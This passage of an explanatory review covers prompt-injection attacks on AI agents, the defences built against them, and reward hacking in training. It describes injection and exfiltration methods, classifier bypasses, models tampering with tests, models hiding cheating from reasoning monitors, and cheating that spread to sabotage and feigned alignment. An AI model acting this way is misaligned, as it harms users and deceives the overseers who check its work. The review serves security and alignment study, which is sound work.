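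Results can also vary greatly between tests. Mythos 5 was among the best models on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against it only 2.6% of the time. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, professional testers succeeded in 29.7% of their attempts on the same model and hijacked it in 71 of 129 environments. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the benchmark, but attacks on it in the browser test had a success rate of only 0.93%. These results are for the models without the external safeguards that Anthropic always ships with its browser agent. Still, they are a reason to distrust any single number as a measure of a model's resistance.

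Newer models can do much better on the same test, though. On the browser test, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, both with reasoning on. On the coding test, it fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. The coding results may slightly overstate Opus 5's advantage, because Anthropic tuned the attacker on an earlier set of models before using it on Opus 5.

#### Models released since the summer

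The trend seems to have continued. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. Google's recent Gemini models have caught up. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks people wrote for the Gray Swan competition now succeed against these models and some Claude models.

The evidence for OpenAI's newer models is second-hand. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. When the hostile instruction came from a document, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, so just under 3% of attacks on Sol succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar attack success rate of 3.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the two figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether OpenAI has made progress. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% when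 the hostile instruction came from the user's side of the conversation, but the lower score matters more for an agent that reads web pages and email.

### Sixteen agents against one model

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether prompt injection is nearly solved, as it might seem if the best models resist 99% of the attacks that skilled people wrote for a competition. They used a stronger attacker and gave it a different goal.

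The researchers built 100 scenarios, each with tools from two unrelated fields. In one, a student asks an assistant to book a chemistry tutor. The assistant makes the booking and receives a confirmation containing the attacker's text, which is meant to make it call a health-tracking tool and record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant calls the tool the attacker chose, with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted.

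Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, worked on each scenario. An agent could try an injection on the defending model, see what the model did and receive a score, with partial credit for a near miss. The agents posted notes to shared whiteboards and could look up the best attempts so far on leaderboards. Each team started with a strategy from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. Each agent had 20 tries, so there were at most 320 attempts per scenario. The defending models reasoned before they acted, but the attackers could not see that reasoning.

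The researchers switched off Google's external defences against prompt injection, so the results reflect only the models' own resistance. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
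|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust defender. It resisted the weaker attackers in every scenario, but with Argon itself as the attacker, it failed in 13 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34 after 320. The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in only about 1% of scenarios at the full budget, despite their high scores on capability tests.

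Argon was the strongest attacker against every defender. The ranking of the others is less clear, and an attacker built on Gemini 3.7 Flash did no better on average than one built on 3.6. The researchers found that Argon's agents checked the leaderboards more often, converged on promising ideas sooner, and were better at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task required, as in the attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching.

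#### When later attempts work better

The later attempts on Argon were more productive than the earlier ones. If attacks had kept breaking its remaining scenarios at the rate of the first 150 attempts, about 26 would have been broken by the 320th, but 34 were. With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, repeated attempts gained less than the simple formula predicts. The benchmark for Sol replayed fixed attacks, so nothing learned from one attempt could improve the next. DeepMind's agents learned from earlier attempts, which more than made up for the easy scenarios being broken first. Attacks were still breaking new Argon scenarios when the budget ran out, so the 66% score describes its resistance only at 320 attempts.

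The attackers became even stronger when they could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. For the main results, the researchers kept the collection of strategies fixed. In a separate run, they started with an empty collection and added to it after each success. With Argon attacking, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios with the fixed collection, but in only 5% with the growing one. The researchers report this comparison only for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so how far Argon's own 87% would fall is unknown. A patient attacker would certainly keep track of what worked, so in that respect the main table overstates how well the models resist attacks.

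In other respects it is too harsh, because a real attacker rarely gets a score for a near miss and usually doesn't know what the user has asked for or which tools the agent has. Hundreds of attempts on one person's assistant would also risk detection. An attacker can reduce that risk by rehearsing on a private copy of the setting, as GPT-Red did before it attacked OpenAI's vending machine agent. If the model is open-weight, its developer would have no way to notice the rehearsal.

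### What a harmless target measures

DeepMind's researchers deliberately chose injection goals that look harmless, such as recording a made-up heart rate. A model can resist an injection either by recognising that the instruction doesn't come from the user or by refusing instructions that look harmful, whatever their source. A test with malicious goals doesn't separate the two. When the goal looks harmless, the only reason to refuse is that the user never asked for the action, so the test measures whether the model can distinguish the user's instructions from injected ones.

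Tests with harmless goals are a fair way to measure the weakness behind prompt injection, but an unreliable guide to how often attackers could cause serious harm. A model that follows an injected instruction to record a pointless heart rate might well refuse to send the user's passwords to a stranger. One pair of results suggests that the type of goal could make a large difference. When GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, it succeeded in about 89% of the harmless scenarios. A version of the same attack succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios on AgentDojo, where the goals are openly malicious. However, the AgentDojo runs allowed only 25 attempts and left Google's external defences on, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the goals.

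Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to a harmful whole. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for an administrator. But an attacker who does all three in that order and keeps the key can demand payment to unlock the files, which is a ransomware attack. The argument is right in principle, but the experiment asked for only one tool call at a time. An attack with several steps fails if any step fails, and a model may become suspicious partway through.

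A better reason to take the result seriously is that many damaging actions look harmless to the model. Marking an email as read can do damage if the email contains a deadline, as can approving an invoice that turns out to be fake. The heart rate would also matter if a doctor relied on it. The model can't recognise the harm in such cases because it depends on facts the model doesn't have. The DeepMind figures probably overstate the risk of blatant theft, but they may be fairly accurate for fraud that resembles ordinary office work.

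### Attacks outside the laboratory

Testers can calculate a success rate because they know how many attacks they made, but nobody has that count for real attacks. Failed injections mostly go unnoticed, and successful ones may leave no sign in the agent's answer, which is why Gray Swan made concealment part of its competition. Public evidence consists mainly of individual cases and flaws that companies have had to fix.

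Some researchers have put instructions in their own papers asking for a favourable review, in case the reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Unlike attackers in a laboratory, they don't know which model will read the paper, can't see its response and have only one attempt. Attackers in this position are much weaker than the entrants in the Gray Swan competition, let alone DeepMind's agents.

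EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in mid-2025, was more serious. Copilot has access to a company's email and documents. Cross describes how an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden text that made Copilot pass confidential data to the attacker when it processed the email in the background. The employee didn't have to click on anything. EchoLeak's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities establishes that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that a criminal ever used it.

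Estimates of the damage need similar care. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection, and soon afterwards mentions the theft of $40 million from Step Finance, a cryptocurrency company. But the thieves broke into executives' devices, and no AI agent was involved.

A low success rate is less reassuring when one piece of text can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an injection, and the average injection works 0.2% of the time, the page would hijack about 20 agents on average. But the number would vary widely between pages, because all 10,000 agents read the same text and many may run on the same model. When Gray Swan's researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Most injections would therefore hijack almost no agents, while a few might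 hijack thousands, although agents doing different tasks would not all react alike.

An injection might also spread by itself. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI's testers found injections that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into whatever it wrote, including email replies, files and Slack messages. Any agent that read those would then receive the attack from a colleague's account rather than a stranger's. The tests show that such injections are possible, but they don't show that any are in circulation.

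The damage a successful injection can do depends on the software around the model. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that let a prompt injection run unauthorised code. The flaws were in how the framework connected the model's output to its tools, so the fix was to ordinary software. Engineers are much better at repairing such software than at making a model immune to injection.

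## Can an agent be secured when its model can be fooled?

An agent's actions all pass through ordinary software, so engineers can limit the damage from prompt injection without making the model harder to fool. In a system-level defence, that software blocks any action the rules don't permit, whatever the model has read.

This approach limits what an agent is permitted to do instead of screening the text it reads. In mid-2026 hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to a new email address, as Willison recounts in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. Such a request contains little that a filter for suspicious text could have detected. The mistake was letting a chatbot rush anyone through account recovery.

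Ordinary logins don't stop a fooled agent, because it usually works with its user's login. The resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas would have come from the user's real account. OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take.

### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out. Whoever wrote the content can then try to make the agent leak the data. The remedy is to remove one of the three abilities, and Willison thinks sending data out is the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful.

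OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outgoing network requests. An injection can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the attacker has fewer ways to receive data.

Designers can easily overlook ways for an agent to leak data. Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an injection couldn't make Claude leak private data by putting it in an address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the order in which Claude followed the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed this loophole.

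Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as leaking data.

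An email assistant naturally has all three. To follow the rule, its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have the user approve any message to an unfamiliar recipient. Each option makes the assistant less useful or adds work for the user. The rule is also crude, because it applies to everything the agent does in a session, including actions that no untrusted text has influenced.

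### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the work without seeing any untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from the DeepMind paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request like this:

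1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. The interpreter stores both without showing them to the privileged model, and tags them as coming from the notes.
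4. The interpreter fetches the document.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the action and the tags on everything it uses. If the recipient isn't trusted, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to forward the whole inbox. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. The attacker can't add actions, but by editing the notes can still change the values that the planned actions use.

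For example, the attacker could replace Bob's address. Under Willison's original design, the document would then go to the attacker. Willison credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw. CaMeL's policy catches the false address because it came from the notes. But Bob's real address would come from the same notes and have the same tag. Unless Bob is already on a list of trusted recipients, the user gets the same question in both cases and has to notice when the address is wrong.

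The attacker could also replace the document's name so that Bob receives the wrong file. The policy can stop this if Bob isn't allowed to read that file, but if he is, the email breaks no rule and is sent.

The protection CaMeL provides therefore depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such agents, includes an example in which an email's subject and body must be trusted but its recipient doesn't have to be. An attacker who could not change the subject or body might still change who receives the email.

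CaMeL also checks each action separately, just before it happens, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole job. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. Their extension checks the entire program before it runs. If some path through it would break a rule, the extension prompts the privileged model to fix the program.

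#### The cost in finished tasks

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), those figures are for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

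*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five other models and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With no attacker present, GPT-5.4-mini finished 53% of tasks with CaMeL and 77% without it, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash finished 39% with it and 90% without it. These results aren't directly comparable with the original ones because *AutoDojo* left out AgentDojo's office tasks. Still, the original drop of seven percentage points clearly doesn't hold in general. Part of the reason may be that some models are bad at the difficult task of writing a correct program for data they haven't seen.

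### Labels and per-task permissions

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also tracks where data comes from, but lets the model choose its actions one at a time. Every piece of data has a label for trust and a label for confidentiality. Anything made partly from untrusted text counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev another, then only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

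{Ann, Ben, Cho} ∩ {Ben, Cho, Dev} = {Ben, Cho}.

A simple agent with such labels soon becomes useless, because the first untrusted email it reads makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name and showing the planning model only that name. If the planning model needs information from the email, a quarantined model can read it and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes or no can't carry a new instruction, so a policy may allow the answer to influence a later action. A manipulated answer could still do harm if the question were whether to approve an invoice.

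FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded without them, so separating the models was not enough. The labels also cover only data that passes directly from one place to another, so they don't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions, as in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, but it would forbid almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read something private.

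*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the actions its current task requires. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tools and arguments, such as sending Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks every action against the list. The language model can propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change adds permissions. Changes that add permissions need approval, and the rest take effect immediately.

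Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the number of tasks finished. The researchers got this result while automatically approving every added permission, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attack succeeded.

Their main example shows why someone has to make that decision. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. One item is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs new permissions to read those emails and post a message. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also need a new permission. Both requests come from the text of an email. The solver can prove that both add permissions, but it can't determine which one the user would want.

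### Testing the rules against adaptive attackers

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were system-level. Ma and colleagues tested four system-level defences, along with four filters and two defences that only change the prompt. Their attacker was a language model that was given each injection's success rate but couldn't see the agent, the defence or the user's request. It had six rounds to improve each injection. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to hijack.

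| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent (system-level) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE (system-level) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (system-level) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

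DRIFT uses a language model to help hold the agent to a plan. ROPE, which Ma and several of the same colleagues developed, blocks a sensitive action if its details came from untrusted text. The adaptive attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed ones because the researchers didn't let the attacker reuse a known attack unchanged.

PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones through. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The fixed attack put a command in the file, and PIGuard removed it. The adaptive attack made the file look like a normal invoice with a new account to pay. The file contained no command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

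A system-level defence can stop that payment by checking where the account number came from. But a legitimate bill also contains an account number, so the same check would stop the agent from paying a new supplier unless someone approved the payment.

These differences shrink with newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with no defence, 5.1% with PIGuard and 1.5% with Progent. The ranking is the same, but the 28.0% figure is not typical of current agents.

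Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately, with a small open-weight model as the agent. They disguised the malicious action as a routine step so that the language model that writes Progent's permissions would allow it. With Progent, the disguised attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for fixed attacks without it. Progent's developers had already tried similar adaptive attacks, with similar results.

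This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a skilled attacker. The researchers used a single handmade template, and the disguise probably also made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of defence. However, they do report that Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent finished under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

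Neither team used an attacker nearly as strong as the sixteen cooperating agents that DeepMind used against Gemini. Narisetty and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could reach a harmful goal using only permitted actions, without having to defeat the check.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

System-level defences work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 31.1% when some details were in a file. They succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list", though this group had only 24 test cases.

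The system-level defences mostly avoided this pattern. But on many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent only read permission, which keeps the user safe but may leave the tasks undone.

On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini finished from 46.7% to 6.7%. In an earlier study that Ma and colleagues cite, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent finished no tasks. With ROPE, the agent finished 43.3% of tasks and only 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded, so a defense doesn't have to prevent the agent from finishing most of the tasks it could otherwise do.

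Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge that this would fall to users. A company can do this for an agent with a narrow job, such as issuing refunds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers who recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. But people want a general assistant for arbitrary tasks, and few of them could write its policies. Even Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions.

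The labels can also be wrong. These systems usually trust whatever the user types, so if the user pastes in a stranger's text, the agent treats it as the user's own.

### Asking the user for approval

When the rules can't settle a case, Meta, CaMeL and Progent can all refer it to a person. This works only if people read the requests, and data from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest they mostly don't. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, though this figure alone is weak evidence because most of the requests are harmless.

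The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most approval requests with a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

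Fewer and more meaningful approval requests might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Users probably reject many of those plans over quality, not safety, but the rejections show that people read some of what they are asked to approve. Progent is promising in this respect, because only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo added permissions and so needed approval.

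Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but worries about the 11% of dangerous commands it missed. He prefers to run agents in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can reach even if nobody recognises the attack, but it helps little if the agent's job requires access to the data the attacker wants.

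### Harm without a forbidden action

Permission checks don't protect a user from false information. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a supplier is reliable, and text planted in a web page makes the agent report, falsely, that the supplier is bankrupt. The user then cancels the contract. The agent has only read a page and answered a question, both of which it was supposed to do.

CaMeL explicitly excludes this kind of harm from its goals, and Progent doesn't cover it either. Meta counts misinformation among the less serious consequences of injection. That may be right for a casual question, but the severity depends on what the user does with the answer. For example, an agent that can't make a payment without approval can still cause one if its summary persuades the user to make it.

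## Why does training teach models to cheat on tasks?

An agent can also fail its user without being attacked. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one.

### When a score can be gamed

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true objective, what the developer wants, stays flat or falls. In a well-known early case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

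Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the average reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

In words, a change from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real result worse.

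Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so this proxy reward is hackable. A reward for the attic and the bedroom looks safer, because any plan that earns more of it leaves at least as many rooms clean.

That stops being true if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing on the others. It earns an average reward of ½ per day, while a robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns nothing, even though it gives the owner twice as many clean rooms. Language models do act at random, since they pick each token according to learned probabilities.

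Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy can normally increase a proxy reward while reducing the true reward. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes it. If the proxy and the true objective assign different relative values to the actions, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. When policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy avoids this problem only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if it gives every policy the same reward and so teaches nothing.

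The definition is very strict, because a proxy with one obscure flaw counts as hackable just as a terrible one does. It also doesn't predict whether training will find the flaw. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking by a threshold, which is met when the policy that does best on the proxy does worse on the true objective than a reference policy, such as the model before this training. This is closer to what a developer worries about, but it would miss a model that cheats on some tasks and improves enough on the rest to compensate.

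*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the flaw can be in the reward or in the environment where the model works. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built examples of both in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In a medical chat, a model earned a full point for agreeing with a physician's answer but half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, so it could earn reward through flattery. The developer would have to change the reward to fix this. In a coding task, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. The reward in that task was reasonable, so the fix would be to protect the function.

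### Why hard tasks favour cheating

Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of visible tests. In a common training method, the model makes perhaps 16 attempts at the same task, and the update makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. But if 15 honest attempts fail and one passes because its program detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them, the update makes the model more likely to cheat in this way.

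How quickly cheating spreads depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Let *q* be that success rate, and suppose cheating always works. As a simplification, suppose also that after each update the model uses each approach in proportion to the total reward that approach just earned. Each update then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/*q*. The table starts with a model that cheats in 1% of its attempts.

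| Honest attempts that succeed | Cheating after 1 update | After 3 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 91% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real updates are much smaller, so only the comparison between rows matters. On the easy task, cheating would take 44 updates to reach half of all attempts, and by then the model would probably have learned to solve the task nearly every time, so cheating would no longer have an advantage. On the hard task, cheating becomes the model's main strategy before it has had much chance to learn the task. On an impossible task, only cheating can get any reward.

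Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a behaviour's frequency = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *s* is 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and *ω* is the factor by which the update changes that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs that show the behaviour have a higher average *ω* than outputs that don't. So a behaviour can spread without being the reason for the reward, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded. The rule also implies that a behaviour the model never produces cannot spread.

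Rare cheats therefore matter a good deal, and so does the number of attempts at each task. If a model cheats 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a cheat, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found in 325 training runs on coding tasks that cheating became widespread sooner when models made more attempts per task. The cheating rate before training was not enough on its own to predict when this would happen, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where half their attempts were cheats.

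The order of the tasks also mattered. Deng and colleagues roughly doubled the time before cheating became dominant by rearranging the same tasks. Ordering them from easy to hard made cheating worse, perhaps because the hard tasks then arrive together, and training has few honest successes to reward alongside the cheats. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training can reduce cheating, as the table would suggest. Similarly, most of the finished models tested in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cheated more often on harder puzzles.

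### How 1.2% of bad examples can spread

Cheating is usually hard to count because it takes a lot of work to check whether a program does what its user wanted. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. The model works with two files, one holding the problem and the other the test. It earns the proxy reward if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic solves the original problem, and they count an attempt as cheating if it passes the test without solving the problem.

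A loophole alone isn't always enough to teach a model to cheat. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning with this reward, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the game.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a step that developers often use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning: training it to imitate a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, or about 1.2%, were cheats. The stronger model had sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept those attempts because they had passed.

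This small fraction changed what some of the six models learned next. The models still almost never cheated after the imitation stage, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. It is unclear from the experiment why these models cheated less. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems.

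The examples also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always made the test accept anything, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating by itself, changed the target to a number it could reach.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the models could see up to three of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Most of the cheating solutions had the expected answers written into them, which is not what the arithmetic game had rewarded, so the models had apparently learned something more general than one trick. However, the 38% relies on another language model to judge which solutions cheated, and its judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with people's.

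### Penalties that hide the cheating

Penalising cheating during training can work if the penalty depends on what the model did. In Countdown-Code, every cheat required changing a file, so comparing files could detect it. Penalties based on this check brought cheating below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also reduced cheating, but the strictest version left the model unable to solve any problems.

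A penalty can discourage cheating without catching every cheat. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Cheating was then worth an average of 0.8 points, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Real monitors did worse because their mistakes follow patterns, which the models learned to exploit.

Many models reason in text before they answer, and a model about to cheat often writes that it will, which makes this text attractive to monitor. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of what happens when training penalises such text. As Khalifa and colleagues summarise it, a reasoning model with access to its program and the tests first learned blatant cheats, such as rewriting the script that graded it. Under further pressure, it learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still cheating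 at a high rate.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that indicate cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

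The same selection process explains this. Of every 1,000 cheats at the start, 888 came with reasoning that revealed the cheating and risked the penalty, and 112 were silent. Both kinds could pass the task, so the update favoured the silent ones. If the solution features fairly measure how much the model cheated, the 1,000 cheats had risen to 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent cheating had quadrupled, while openly discussed cheating had fallen by only about a tenth. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the penalty was working.

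This was one small run, not part of training any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Even when developers leave a model's reasoning alone, it may not reveal that the model is going to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that, in runs at AISI, models worked on an honest solution in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This happened more in a run with a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, a common setting that isn't aimed at cheating. They compared only a few runs, so they don't claim to have shown the cause.

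Researchers can also look for cheating without relying on what a model says. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) cut a model's reasoning short to see how early it can produce an answer that earns the reward. If the model needs very little reasoning to do this on a hard problem, it has probably found a shortcut.

### Does cheating lead to other misbehaviour?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model can learn from special-casing tests to deceive people in general. That would be much worse than the special-casing itself, which is a nuisance to programmers.

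Researchers taught a model a few cheats, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented documents about them, and then trained it on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, they tested it in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, although the coding tasks had rewarded none of these behaviours.

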